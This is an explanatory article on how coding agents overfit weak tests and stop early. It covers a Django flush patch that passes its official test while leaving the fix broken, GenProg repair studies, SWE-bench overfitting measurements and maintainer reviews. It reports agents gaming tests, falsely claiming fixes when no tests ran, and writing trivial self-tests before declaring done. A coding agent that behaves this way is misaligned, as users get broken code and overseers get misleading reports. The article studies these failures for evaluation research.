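# Why coding agents overfit weak tests and stop early, and what end-to-end checks add

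## How tests steer a coding agent and tell it when to finish

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it declares the task finished. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, add features and build whole programs from a written request. A program called a scaffold, sometimes called a harness, gives the model its tools, feeds back the results and sets the rules for finishing. Agents commonly check their work by running tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare what it does with what it should do.

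Critics argue that this practice turns the tests into the target, and they point to two failures. Overfitting to tests means writing code that passes the tests at hand but doesn't meet the requirement they stand for. Early stopping means ending the task when a check passes, even though the code does not yet meet the request. Either failure can occur without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An agent may work for hours on code that fits only its tests, or it may write sound code for half of a request and then stop.

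### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a final message to the user. After a tool call, the scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

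Given a bug report, the agent typically reads the request, searches the project for the relevant code, edits a file and runs some tests. It then reads the failure messages, revises the edit and runs the tests again. At some point it writes a closing message saying the work is done. The model generates this message the same way as its other output, and the basic loop doesn't require the agent to pass any tests, or even run any, before writing it.

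A failing test shows the agent what to fix, such as a function that returned the wrong value, and a passing test gives it a reason to stop. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends using a check to decide when to stop. Without one, the guide warns, "looks done" is the only signal available, whereas an agent with a check "iterates until the check passes". The guide says users can ask for this in the prompt or set a goal that a separate evaluator re-examines after every turn. A stricter option is a script that blocks the turn from ending until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the block after eight consecutive refusals. The check's coverage matters more as users tie the finish to it more firmly.

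Some of what agents call testing helps steer their work but doesn't tell them when to finish. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of six models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects that scores each solution with tests from the project's own fix. In the test files that the agents wrote, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which check a condition. A printed value can help an agent decide on its next edit, but printing gives no pass or fail result, so the agent has to judge for itself whether the value is right.

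### Kinds of test, and why programmers like the small ones

A unit test checks a small piece of code, which at Google means something like a single class or method. A unit test for an online shop might pass three prices to the function that adds up a basket and compare the sum with the expected total. An end-to-end check runs the finished program through the interface a user would use and observes what it does. For the same shop, it might open the site in a browser, fill a basket, pay, and look for the order. Bender (2016), in Google's *Testing on the Toilet* series, says such a test treats everything between the two ends of the system as a black box.

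It also matters who writes a test and whether the agent can see it. Given tests come with the task, and the agent can run them while it works. Self-written tests are those the agent writes to check its own work. Hidden tests score the result, and the agent never sees them. An agent can shape its code around a given test because it can rerun the test after each edit and often read its source, but it gets no such feedback from a hidden test. Researchers therefore often measure overfitting as the gap between results on given and hidden tests.

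A weak test is one that some wrong programs pass. Almost every test is weak by this definition, so what matters in practice is how many wrong programs pass, and which ones. A false pass is a passing result on code that does not do what the user asked. In an example from Google, a test creates a user account and checks that the program called the database's "put" function. If a bug deletes the record a moment later, the test still passes. A better test looks up the user in the system and checks that a result comes back. Both are unit tests, so narrow scope alone does not explain why the first is weak.

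According to Google, small unit tests are fast and deterministic, programmers can write them alongside the code, and failures are easy to understand because each test concerns one part of the system. The company suggests about 80% unit tests and 20% broader ones. Google's *Fixing test hourglass* (2020) describes the same preference as a pyramid, with many unit tests at the base and a few large end-to-end tests at the top. According to Bender, end-to-end tests are slower, take more work to maintain and are more "flaky", meaning they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the code. He advises setting aside at least a week per quarter to keep each one stable.

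Speed and repeatability matter at least as much for an agent as for a person, because an agent may run the same test after every edit and needs to know that any change in the result came from that edit. The concern about maintenance applies less to agents. Bender's estimate is for tests that a company keeps for years, but an agent that opens the finished program once before stopping creates no test to maintain.

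Test-driven work means writing the test before the code. For bug fixes, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends having the agent reproduce the bug as a test, confirming that the test fails for the expected reason, saving it, and only then asking for a fix, with the test file locked against edits. The lock is sensible because it prevents the agent from weakening the test to make it pass. The guide also calls the passing test "proof the bug is gone", which is too strong, because the test proves only that one reproduction of the bug no longer fails.

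### The argument, claim by claim

Critics of using tests as a coding agent's target make four claims: tests cover only part of what was intended, revising code until it passes selects for code that passes, an agent that wrote both the code and the tests may put the same misunderstanding into both, and the agent stops working once the tests pass. Any of these can be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

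The least controversial point is that tests cover only part of what a user wants. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes every automatic check as a proxy for human intent, and says unit tests check "only a thin layer of intent". This is partly because users often cannot state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports one case in which a patch to Django, a Python web framework, passes the project's official check even though the operation named in the request still has no effect.

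The claim about selection is that an agent that revises until the tests pass discards versions that fail and keeps the first that passes. If that version is wrong, the agent has no failing test to prompt more work. This can happen without any intention to cheat. The problem is older than language models, since research on automatic program repair also encountered patches that fit the tests but were wrong. SpecBench tests this claim and the one about coverage by comparing success on visible tests with success when features have to work together.

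*Building to the Test* (2026) also complicates the account of selection. Its agents had to deliver a software library. With the tests in the loop, they satisfied them by placing the tested state directly in a throwaway demo, and left the library itself unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library, so neither setup gave the user what they had asked for.

Selection by tests also happens during training, when developers reward a model for passing them. The reward changes the model's habits as well as its current patch. In an automated review, the Qwen Team flagged 30% of training runs for overfitting to visible tests. The flagged runs solved 51.6% of their tasks, compared with an average of 60.0% across runs, though hard tasks may cause both the overfitting and the failures. Training experiments can test whether the reward itself teaches an agent to fit tests.

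The third claim applies to tests the agent writes itself. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes inactive accounts, meaning those unused for a year, but the agent takes "inactive" to mean unused for a month. It writes the function that way, then writes a test that expects an account unused for two months to be removed. The test passes even though both it and the function are wrong. Chen and colleagues note that incorrect expectations in an agent's tests can also misdirect repairs, but they did not measure how often this happens. Anthropic's guide recommends having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent does not grade its own work, but offers no measurements to support this advice.

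An agent can also write a weak test without misunderstanding anything. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu retells an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind study of training methods. An agent first writes a test that an empty list should give an empty list, then writes a function that returns an empty list whatever the input. The test is correct but almost worthless, since this function passes it. Researchers have measured how many deliberately broken programs self-written tests detect, and those measurements are relevant to both problems.

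The tests an agent writes itself may also affect the outcome less than either side assumes. Chen and colleagues changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of issues each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents could still run the project's own tests and quick checks on the command line, so the study did not compare testing with no testing.

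The explanation for early stopping depends on the claim that an agent stops searching once its tests pass, and this claim has less support. Fu bases it on his experience training large coding agents. He describes an agent that would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. He gives no count in the essay of how often he saw this. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly on recorded runs in *Done, But Still Working* and found that agents often continue after their own tests pass, with large differences between models and scaffolds.

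Agents differ just as widely in whether they try the finished program before stopping. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the finished demo program in every trial, while Gemini Flash never did. A general claim that coding agents do or don't stop too early would therefore be wrong about some of them.

End-to-end checks can cover more of the user's intent than weak tests do, and a scaffold that requires one before the agent finishes can delay a premature stop. But an agent that revises its code until an end-to-end check passes can overfit that check too. If the agent also chooses what to try in the running program, any misreading of the request carries over into the check.

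### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how coverage and selection combine; the numbers come from no experiment. Suppose that half of an agent's attempts at a task are correct. Correct code passes the tests 95% of the time (the other 5% stand for flaky or over-strict tests), and wrong code passes 45% of the time. In 1,000 attempts this gives:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
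| Correct code | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Wrong code | 225 | 275 | 500 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 attempts, 700 pass the tests, and 475 of those (68%) are correct. The tests help somewhat, since an attempt picked without them would be correct only half the time.

If the agent discards each failing attempt and starts again until one passes, it gets a pass within five attempts in 99.8% of cases, and with no limit it eventually reports a pass on every task. Each passing attempt still comes from the same mix of 475 correct and 225 wrong, so only 68% of the results are correct, however many times the agent retries. Per 100 tasks, retrying raises correct deliveries from 47.5 with a single attempt to about 68, but it also raises false passes from 22.5 to about 32. The user no longer sees the 30 failures that would have shown something was wrong.

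In general, if *c* is the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the pass rate of correct code and *b* the pass rate of wrong code, then

P(correct given a pass) = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

The formula does not include the number of retries. Better tests increase the share of passes that are correct by changing *b*. If wrong code passes only 10% of the time, 475 of 525 passes are correct, or 90%. A better agent has a similar effect through *c*. With the original tests and 80% of attempts correct, 89% of passes are correct.

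Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling on real models. They generated at least 200 solutions per task for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, kept those that passed the original tests, and scored them with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are now old and people wrote the tests, so the measured rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

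The invented example makes retrying look more reliable than it would be if some tasks were harder than others. Suppose the agent's attempts are correct 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, with the same tests as before. On the first attempt, 70% still pass, and 68% of those passes are correct. But the hard tasks fail more often at first and so receive most of the retries, and only 19% of passes on hard tasks are correct. Once every task has passed, 57% of the results are correct. The same pattern appears in the data of Stroebl and colleagues. When they assigned a penalty to each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

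Real agents usually see which test failed and revise their code rather than start again, so their attempts are not independent and the calculation no longer applies as it stands. A failure message may lead the agent to the actual fault, which raises *c*, the share of correct code. It may also lead the agent to satisfy only that test, which raises *b*, the pass rate of wrong code. If feedback raises *c* to 70% and *b* to 60%, 79% of passes are correct, up from 68%. If it raises only *b*, to 80%, the figure falls to 54%, and at 95% a pass carries no information. The given tests cannot distinguish these cases, because the agent reports a pass in all of them.

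## A Django fix that passes its test and still does not work

The Django patch in Gao's study passes the official check without making the requested operation work. It comes from an issue about delayed output, listed under benchmark number 13516. The test, the faulty patch and the correct fix are each only a few lines long, so readers can follow exactly how the false pass arises.

### What the issue asked for

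Python collects output in a buffer, a holding area in memory, so text may appear late, as *How to Check if Python's Output Buffering Is Enabled* (2020) explains. In an interactive session, Python sends standard output one line at a time. Otherwise it waits for a larger block, according to the documentation in *always use line-buffering for sys.stderr*, a change to CPython, the standard version of Python. Flushing the buffer sends the waiting text immediately.

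The delay matters for progress messages. Django's `migrate` command applies changes, called migrations, to a database's structure. For each migration, it prints the name, does the work, and then prints "OK" on the same line. Riccardi, in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work*, reported that during a long migration the output stopped at "Running migrations:", and the migration's name appeared only at the end, with the "OK". He expected to see the name before the work began. The command already called `flush()`, but the call had no effect.

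Django commands write through an object called `OutputWrapper`, which adds line endings and colours and passes the text on to the real output. An earlier ticket in Django's bug tracker had traced the fault to this object, whose inherited `flush()` method did nothing. The person who filed that ticket got it working by adding a method that calls the real output's `flush()`. *Putting It All into Context*, a 2025 paper that includes Riccardi's issue as a worked example, *Putting It All into Context* (2025), puts its fix in the same place. The official fix also allows for outputs that have no `flush()` of their own. It reads as follows in Debian's *base.py*, the copy of the file that the Linux distribution Debian publishes, where `self._out` is the real output:

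```python
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
        self._out.flush()
```

### How the faulty patch passes

Django's test runs a small command and replaces the real output's `flush()` with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. Gao summarises the order of events like this:

```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
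```

The first three lines belong to the command and go through the wrapper. The last line checks that something called the real output's `flush()` at some point. With the original code, nothing calls it, so the test fails.

Gao gave the issue to agents running on two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B, each under two conditions. Both Qwen runs produced the same patch. It left the wrapper's `flush()` as ineffective as before and added one line to the end of `write()`:

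```python
self._out.write(style_func(msg))
self._out.flush()   # the added line
```

Every write now flushes the output. During the test, writing "Working..." calls the mock, the explicit `flush()` does nothing, and writing "OK" calls the mock again. Gao traced both calls to the writes. The mock's `called` value is therefore true before the command reaches its explicit flush. The mock library's documentation shows that the value stays true until the mock is reset, and the test never resets it.

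The two Qwen runs also passed the additional official checks that Gao had selected for the issue, and both ended by claiming a fix. Gao counted a completion only if the agent had edited the code, declared the task finished, and obtained passing results from two named checks on the final version, and both checks had to pass again after it stopped. A scaffold that lets an agent finish only when its tests pass would have accepted this patch. The traces don't show why the model put the line in `write()`, so the case is not evidence that it set out to game the test.

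Both Devstral runs added a working `flush()` method with a condition like the official one, and they passed the official checks too.

### Clearing the record before the flush

Gao's follow-up check writes some text, clears the mock's record, and then calls `flush()`. A patch now passes only if the real output receives a new call during that flush. The check doesn't require writes to reach the screen at any particular time. The official fix and both Devstral patches passed, while the Qwen patch failed.

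Another check used an output object that supports writing but has no `flush()` method. The original code and the official fix both work with such an object. The Qwen patch calls `flush()` after every write, which raises an exception, so a command that used to work now crashes.

| Code | Official test | `flush()` after clearing the record | Writing to an output without `flush()` |
|---|---|---|---|
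| Original | Fail | Fail | Works |
| Official fix | Pass | Pass | Works |
| Qwen patch | Pass | Fail | Crashes |
| Devstral patches | Pass | Pass | Works |

The Qwen patch may still give Riccardi what he wanted. Since every write flushes, the name of each update should appear before the work starts. The most obvious end-to-end check for this issue is to watch a slow migration in a terminal, and the patch would probably pass it. Gao doesn't report running that check.

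The explicit call still matters when text reaches the output without going through the wrapper. In one variant of the test, Gao had the command write directly to the real output and then call the wrapper's `flush()`. With the Qwen patch, nothing flushed the text. The crash is stronger evidence against the patch because, however one reads the request, the patch breaks something that worked before.

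A different check, which put one wrapper inside another, also separated the Qwen patch from the Devstral patches. Gao had settled on that check before seeing the results, which removes much of the worry that Gao designed the follow-up to catch a patch already known to be bad.

### Why the test results cannot separate the patches

A careful evaluator might run the official test on the original code and on the official fix as well as on the agent's patch. This confirms that the test detects the bug and that a correct fix can pass. Let *T* be the three results in the order original, agent's patch, official fix, and let *O* be 1 if `flush()` works after the record is cleared and 0 if it doesn't. Then

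*T*(Qwen) = *T*(Devstral) = (fail, pass, pass), but *O*(Qwen) = 0 and *O*(Devstral) = 1.

A rule that takes only *T* as its input receives the same input for both patches, so it must return the same verdict for both and can't accept only the Devstral patch. Running the test again won't distinguish the patches, and neither will a larger set of tests if both patches get the same results on it.

Telling them apart requires other information, such as a test where they differ, a record of which line caused each flush, or the code itself. Gao therefore limits the claim to the three results and does not extend it to tools that record more about each run.

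Recording where a flush came from is tricky. With the correct fix, Gao expected one flush in the official test but saw two. The extra one seems to come from Python's clean-up. Python closes a stream object when it discards it, and closing the stream flushes it. In *Fix ignored exceptions in OutputWrapper.flush()*, Johnson had traced a set of stray error messages to the same behaviour in Django's wrapper.

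Because of this clean-up, the official fix passes the official test even if someone deletes the explicit `flush()` from the command. The test is therefore weaker than it appears from the Qwen patch alone. Trusting a pass only if deleting that line makes the test fail would not solve the problem, because that rule would reject the correct fix.

### How far one patch can be generalised

Gao counts the two identical Qwen patches as one, so the evidence is one faulty patch on one issue. This proves that an official test can accept a patch that leaves the requested operation broken, but it does not establish how often this happens. The study covers 118 repair runs on 31 tasks, which Gao chose because they suited the question. The agent met the rule for a completion in 33 of those runs, summed across Gao's nine groups. Both models are far weaker than those behind the leading commercial agents of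 2026, and a stronger model might put the flush in the right place more often. Estimating how often passing patches are wrong requires larger samples, such as those in program repair and on SWE-bench.

Gao is the study's only author and used OpenAI's Codex to help draft the text and prepare the analysis code. The experimental archive is not yet public, so outsiders cannot check the full set of runs. The flush case is easier to check without it than the rest of the study, because anyone can read Django's test and official fix and work out what a flush inside `write()` would do.

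Other faulty repairs in the study would have been easier to catch, because the agent needed only to run more of the tests that the project already had. On an issue in pytest, a testing tool for Python, both models replaced a comparison that accepted a warning category and its subcategories with one that accepted only an exact match. Their patches passed the two visible checks but failed the project's broader tests. On another Django issue, Qwen corrected the sorting of records by primary key and passed all six final checks, but it also deleted a line that sorted related records. Django's existing tests for that sorting detect the mistake. The flush patch, by contrast, passed every official check that Gao selected for it.

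### Checks that never ran

A check fails when it runs the code and gets an unexpected result. If it never runs, it tells us nothing about the behaviour it was meant to examine, and Gao records it as "unknown". The difference matters because an agent's edit can break the program that runs the tests.

On a different Django issue, a Devstral agent edited `call_command`, the function that starts Django's commands, and used a name it had not imported. The test runner calls the same function at startup, so it crashed before running either of the two requested tests. The agent still claimed to have fixed the issue. In three runs on the same issue, a Qwen agent also broke the test runner but did not claim a fix.

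To find out how the tests would have turned out, Gao used the original function during startup and restored the agent's version before the tests began, doing this for each of the four patches. Both tests now ran, and both failed with every patch. A pass would not have shown that a patch worked, because the code does not normally run this way. Gao demonstrated this with an artificial fault that affected only startup. The faulty code passed when the original function handled startup, although its tests normally could not run at all.

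A Qwen agent caused a similar breakdown in pytest. While working on a problem with the mode of a file object, it deleted a neighbouring function's return value, which pytest needs to start, so none of the four checks could run. When Gao restored only the return value, the three control checks passed and the requested one failed, so the original bug was still there. The agent never claimed success, so the study has one false claim of this kind. Gao does not estimate how common such claims are.

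A scaffold can often detect this problem without analyzing the code. Pytest's *Exit codes* lists separate codes for all tests passing, some tests failing, an internal error, and finding no tests to run. Telling the agent which of these occurred is useful because a missing import and a wrong calculation need different repairs.

Some scripts can report that tests passed when none ran. Gao tested a helper script from Superpowers, a public collection of instructions and tools for coding agents, by running it without npm, the program it needed to start the tests. The script could still end with the message "all tests clean".

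Requiring a recorded pass for every requested check would have blocked the Devstral agent's claim. The Qwen flush patch meets that requirement, so catching it takes a better test.

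## Patches fitted to the tests, from program repair to SWE-bench

Django's test accepted the Qwen flush patch, which was broken. To estimate how often tests accept broken fixes, researchers need many patches and a second way to judge them, such as a separate set of tests or a reviewer who knows the project. They were making such estimates before language models could write patches.

### Program repair in 2015

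GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, started from a program with a known defect and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It deleted lines or copied in lines from elsewhere in the program, ran the tests on each altered version, and built further versions from those that did best. It stopped when a version passed every test or time ran out. GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects.

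*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. It called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every test input, and correct if the patch removed the defect.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
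|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's drop from 55 to 18 came from test scripts that didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a success. Gao's agents also broke the program that ran their tests, but their tests then produced no verdict, whereas GenProg recorded a pass.

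The further drop from 18 to 2 is closer to what critics of coding agents have in mind, because these patches did produce the expected outputs. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to deletions. Typically, the only test that exercised a feature was the one that exposed the defect, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. In one libtiff case, the patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version. To see how much the elaborate search had contributed, the researchers built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools.

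They also repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. In the earlier formula, stronger tests had cut *b*, the pass rate of wrong code, but *c*, the share of correct attempts, was so close to zero that almost no patches were left to accept. Language models can write a far wider range of changes than GenProg could, so some of their patches may still pass better tests.

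In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting with two independent sets of tests. They used 998 faulty versions of six small homework programs from a beginners' C course. For each assignment, the instructor had written one set of tests from the written requirements. The researchers generated the other set, mostly by machine, to exercise every branch of a reference solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) could use the instructor's tests to produce patches, which the researchers then scored with the generated tests.

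For both tools, the median patch passed every test available during the repair and 75% of the held-out tests. Each held-out set had only 6 to 10 tests, so a 75% pass rate means roughly two failures. Giving the tools a larger share of the instructor's tests improved the patches. Programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to get worse than better under repair, presumably because they had more working behaviour to lose.

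The effect was stronger when the researchers swapped the two sets and let the tools work from the generated tests. One student's function was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It failed only when the third number was the median and the second was the smallest. GenProg's patch included these lines:

```c
if ((n1==n2) || (n1==n3) || ((n3<n1) && (n1<n2)))
    return n1;
if (n2<n1)
    return n3;
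```

The second rule returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. For 6, 2 and 8 it gives 8 instead of 6, although the student's version had handled this case correctly. Only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test (2, 0 and 1) the third number happens to be the median. The patch passed all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than before the repair.

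Another GenProg run, with the same tests but a different random seed, produced a patch that returns the third number only after ruling out the other two, which is correct for every input. Both patches passed every test, so the tests could not distinguish the correct patch from the incorrect one.

The students overfitted too. They could submit their work repeatedly and see how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but they couldn't see the tests. Their final versions often failed held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' results and the tools'. The students were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so the comparison can't be extended to professional programmers. But it suggests that this kind of feedback can lead to overfitting even without automated search.

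### When the same model writes the patch and the test

Repair tools in 2015 started with human-written tests. A newly reported bug in a real project usually has no test, so many language-model systems generate one from the bug report. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how far such a test can be trusted in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*.

The experiment used 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each issue, the same model wrote a patch through a system called Agentless and a test through another called e-Otter++. Both systems started from the issue and the project's existing code, without access to the benchmark's hidden tests. A patch counted as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests, either those for the issue or those that protect existing behaviour. The overfitting rate is the share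 of overfitted patches among those that passed the generated test.

The first research question was whether patches overfit before they are revised against the generated test. Of the 229 Claude patches that passed that test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) did.

The next question was what happens when the model can use a failing test to improve its work. For each issue where the patch had failed the generated test, a loop showed the model the test, the relevant code and the output from running the test before and after the patch. The model decided whether the code or the test was at fault and edited it. The loop stopped once the test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code, or after 15 rounds. If a round did not get that far, the loop kept the new version only when it scored higher on this measure:

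score = ⅓ (the test fails on the original code) + ⅓ (the test passes on the patched code) + ⅓ (share of changed lines that the test runs)

The first two terms are 1 if true and 0 if false. No term in the score refers to the issue, so the loop can't detect when the code and the test are based on the same misreading of it.

Among Claude's 220 failing patches, the loop brought 22 to a pass, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o it was 13 of 22. Adding these to the earlier patches gives the overall rates:

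| Model | Stage | Pass the generated test | Of these, fail hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

Most of the newly passing patches were wrong, but this doesn't prove that revision made them wrong. The loop received only issues on which the first attempt had failed its test, and these are probably harder than the rest. The earlier calculation showed the same pattern for retries on hard tasks, even without feedback. The loop did change what a user would see, since 14 wrong Claude patches that had come with a failing test as a warning now came with a passing one.

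Of Claude's 8 successes among the 22, one patch had already passed the hidden test before the loop began, so 7 were new. Two other issues went from solved to unsolved during the loop, which left a net gain of 5 solved issues.

Hiding the generated test from Claude, so that it couldn't copy details from it, did not clearly reduce overfitting. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude only whether the test had passed, 18 patches passed it, and 13 of those failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld the additional information about the code, 14 patches passed the generated test, and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. These samples are too small to distinguish the rates from the original 14 of 22. In both cases, fewer patches passed the generated test than before, and the number of solved issues fell slightly.

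The last experiment tested a limiting case in which the model could revise its code against the hidden tests for the issue. Overfitting here means passing those tests but breaking something else in the project. It happened in 13 of 223 cases with Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 with GPT-4o (11.3%). These rates were much lower than with generated tests, so much of the risk lay in the generated tests. The number of solved issues rose only modestly. The paper's text gives a rise from 229 to 243 for Claude, but its table for this experiment lists only 210 solved, so the exact gain is uncertain.

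The study doesn't show how many failures came from one model misreading the issue in both the patch and the test, which would require a comparison with tests written by a different model or by a person. Some of the tests also missed changed lines. In Claude's sound patches, the generated test typically ran every changed line, while in the overfitted ones the median was below 80%. The averages were much closer, at 95% and 90%, so many overfitted patches passed a test that ran most of the new code without checking the behaviour that mattered. During revision, the models mostly changed the code and kept the test. Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 successful revisions, and only the test in 3.

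Both models are now old. The pipeline also follows fixed steps instead of letting the model decide when it is finished, so the results apply to overfitting but not to early stopping.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes models that adapted their code to visible tests even when the prompt told them not to. In one case, a model called OpenCoder wrote code that passed the whole test suite after seeing only part of it. When it was shown every test, it copied an empty data structure from one of them into its solution, which then failed.

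### What project maintainers reject

SWE-bench's hidden tests leave gaps, even though people wrote them to accompany real fixes and they ought to be better than tests that a model improvises from a bug report. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break behaviour tested in another file and still count as a solution. According to the study, this inflates scores significantly. Gao's pytest example was of this kind. The study also introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix behave differently. Such a difference doesn't prove an error, because a request may allow more than one behaviour.

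A human reviewer can judge things that no test covers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, as if deciding whether to merge them. By METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 appear to be patches that failed the tests, which METR used to check whether maintainers would merge any of them.

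Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so a rejection doesn't always mean the patch is bad. To estimate this noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes without identifying them. The projects had already merged all 47, yet the reviewers approved only 68%. METR then divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

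After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the hidden-test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for noise, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

These figures are not rates of false passes, because reviewers also rejected patches for poor code quality. A user who wants a working feature might accept a patch that a maintainer would send back for cleanup. Reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. METR charts these reasons for each model but gives no overall count of functional errors and quality problems, though its commentary shows that both occurred. Reviewers accepted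 more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that had passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude 4 Opus produced many patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in that area. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

Fussiness over details is unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to something the project could merge. About 85% of the human fixes got at least 80% of the way, including many that reviewers had declined to merge. By that standard, the models still scored roughly half of what they did on the hidden tests. But reviewers may have marked patches down for untidy code, so this measure doesn't isolate functional errors either.

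The study's conditions helped the agents in some ways and hurt them in others. Reviewers ignored missing tests, knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, and could not run the project's usual automated checks. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments, so METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the study found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

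### Tests that accept wrong code and tests that reject right code

Weak tests inflate benchmark scores by accepting wrong code. Tests can also be over-strict, rejecting code that does what was requested and making scores too low.

In the earlier formula, over-strict tests lower *a*, the pass rate of correct code. If the strict requirement is unrelated to correctness, such as an arbitrary function name, it also lowers *b*, the pass rate of wrong code, by the same proportion. In the invented example, halving both would cut the agent's score from 700 to 350 passes per 1,000 attempts, but 68% of those passes would still be correct.

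A much-cited audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found over-strict tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

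One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the request. A patch that produces the right diagrams but gives the function a different name fails before any test checks a diagram. An agent that could see the test while working could use the expected name, so this kind of over-strictness does the most harm when the test is hidden.

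Another task comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where a single human fix had resolved three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed because of the other two.

The audit was unlikely to find many weak tests because of how OpenAI chose the tasks. A weak test makes a task easier to pass, so tasks with weak tests would tend to be among the 362 that o3 solved reliably and the engineers didn't review. The 59.4% is therefore not an estimate for the whole benchmark, or evidence that agents pass with wrong code. It does mean that at least 16% of all 500 tasks, or about 82, are faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed.

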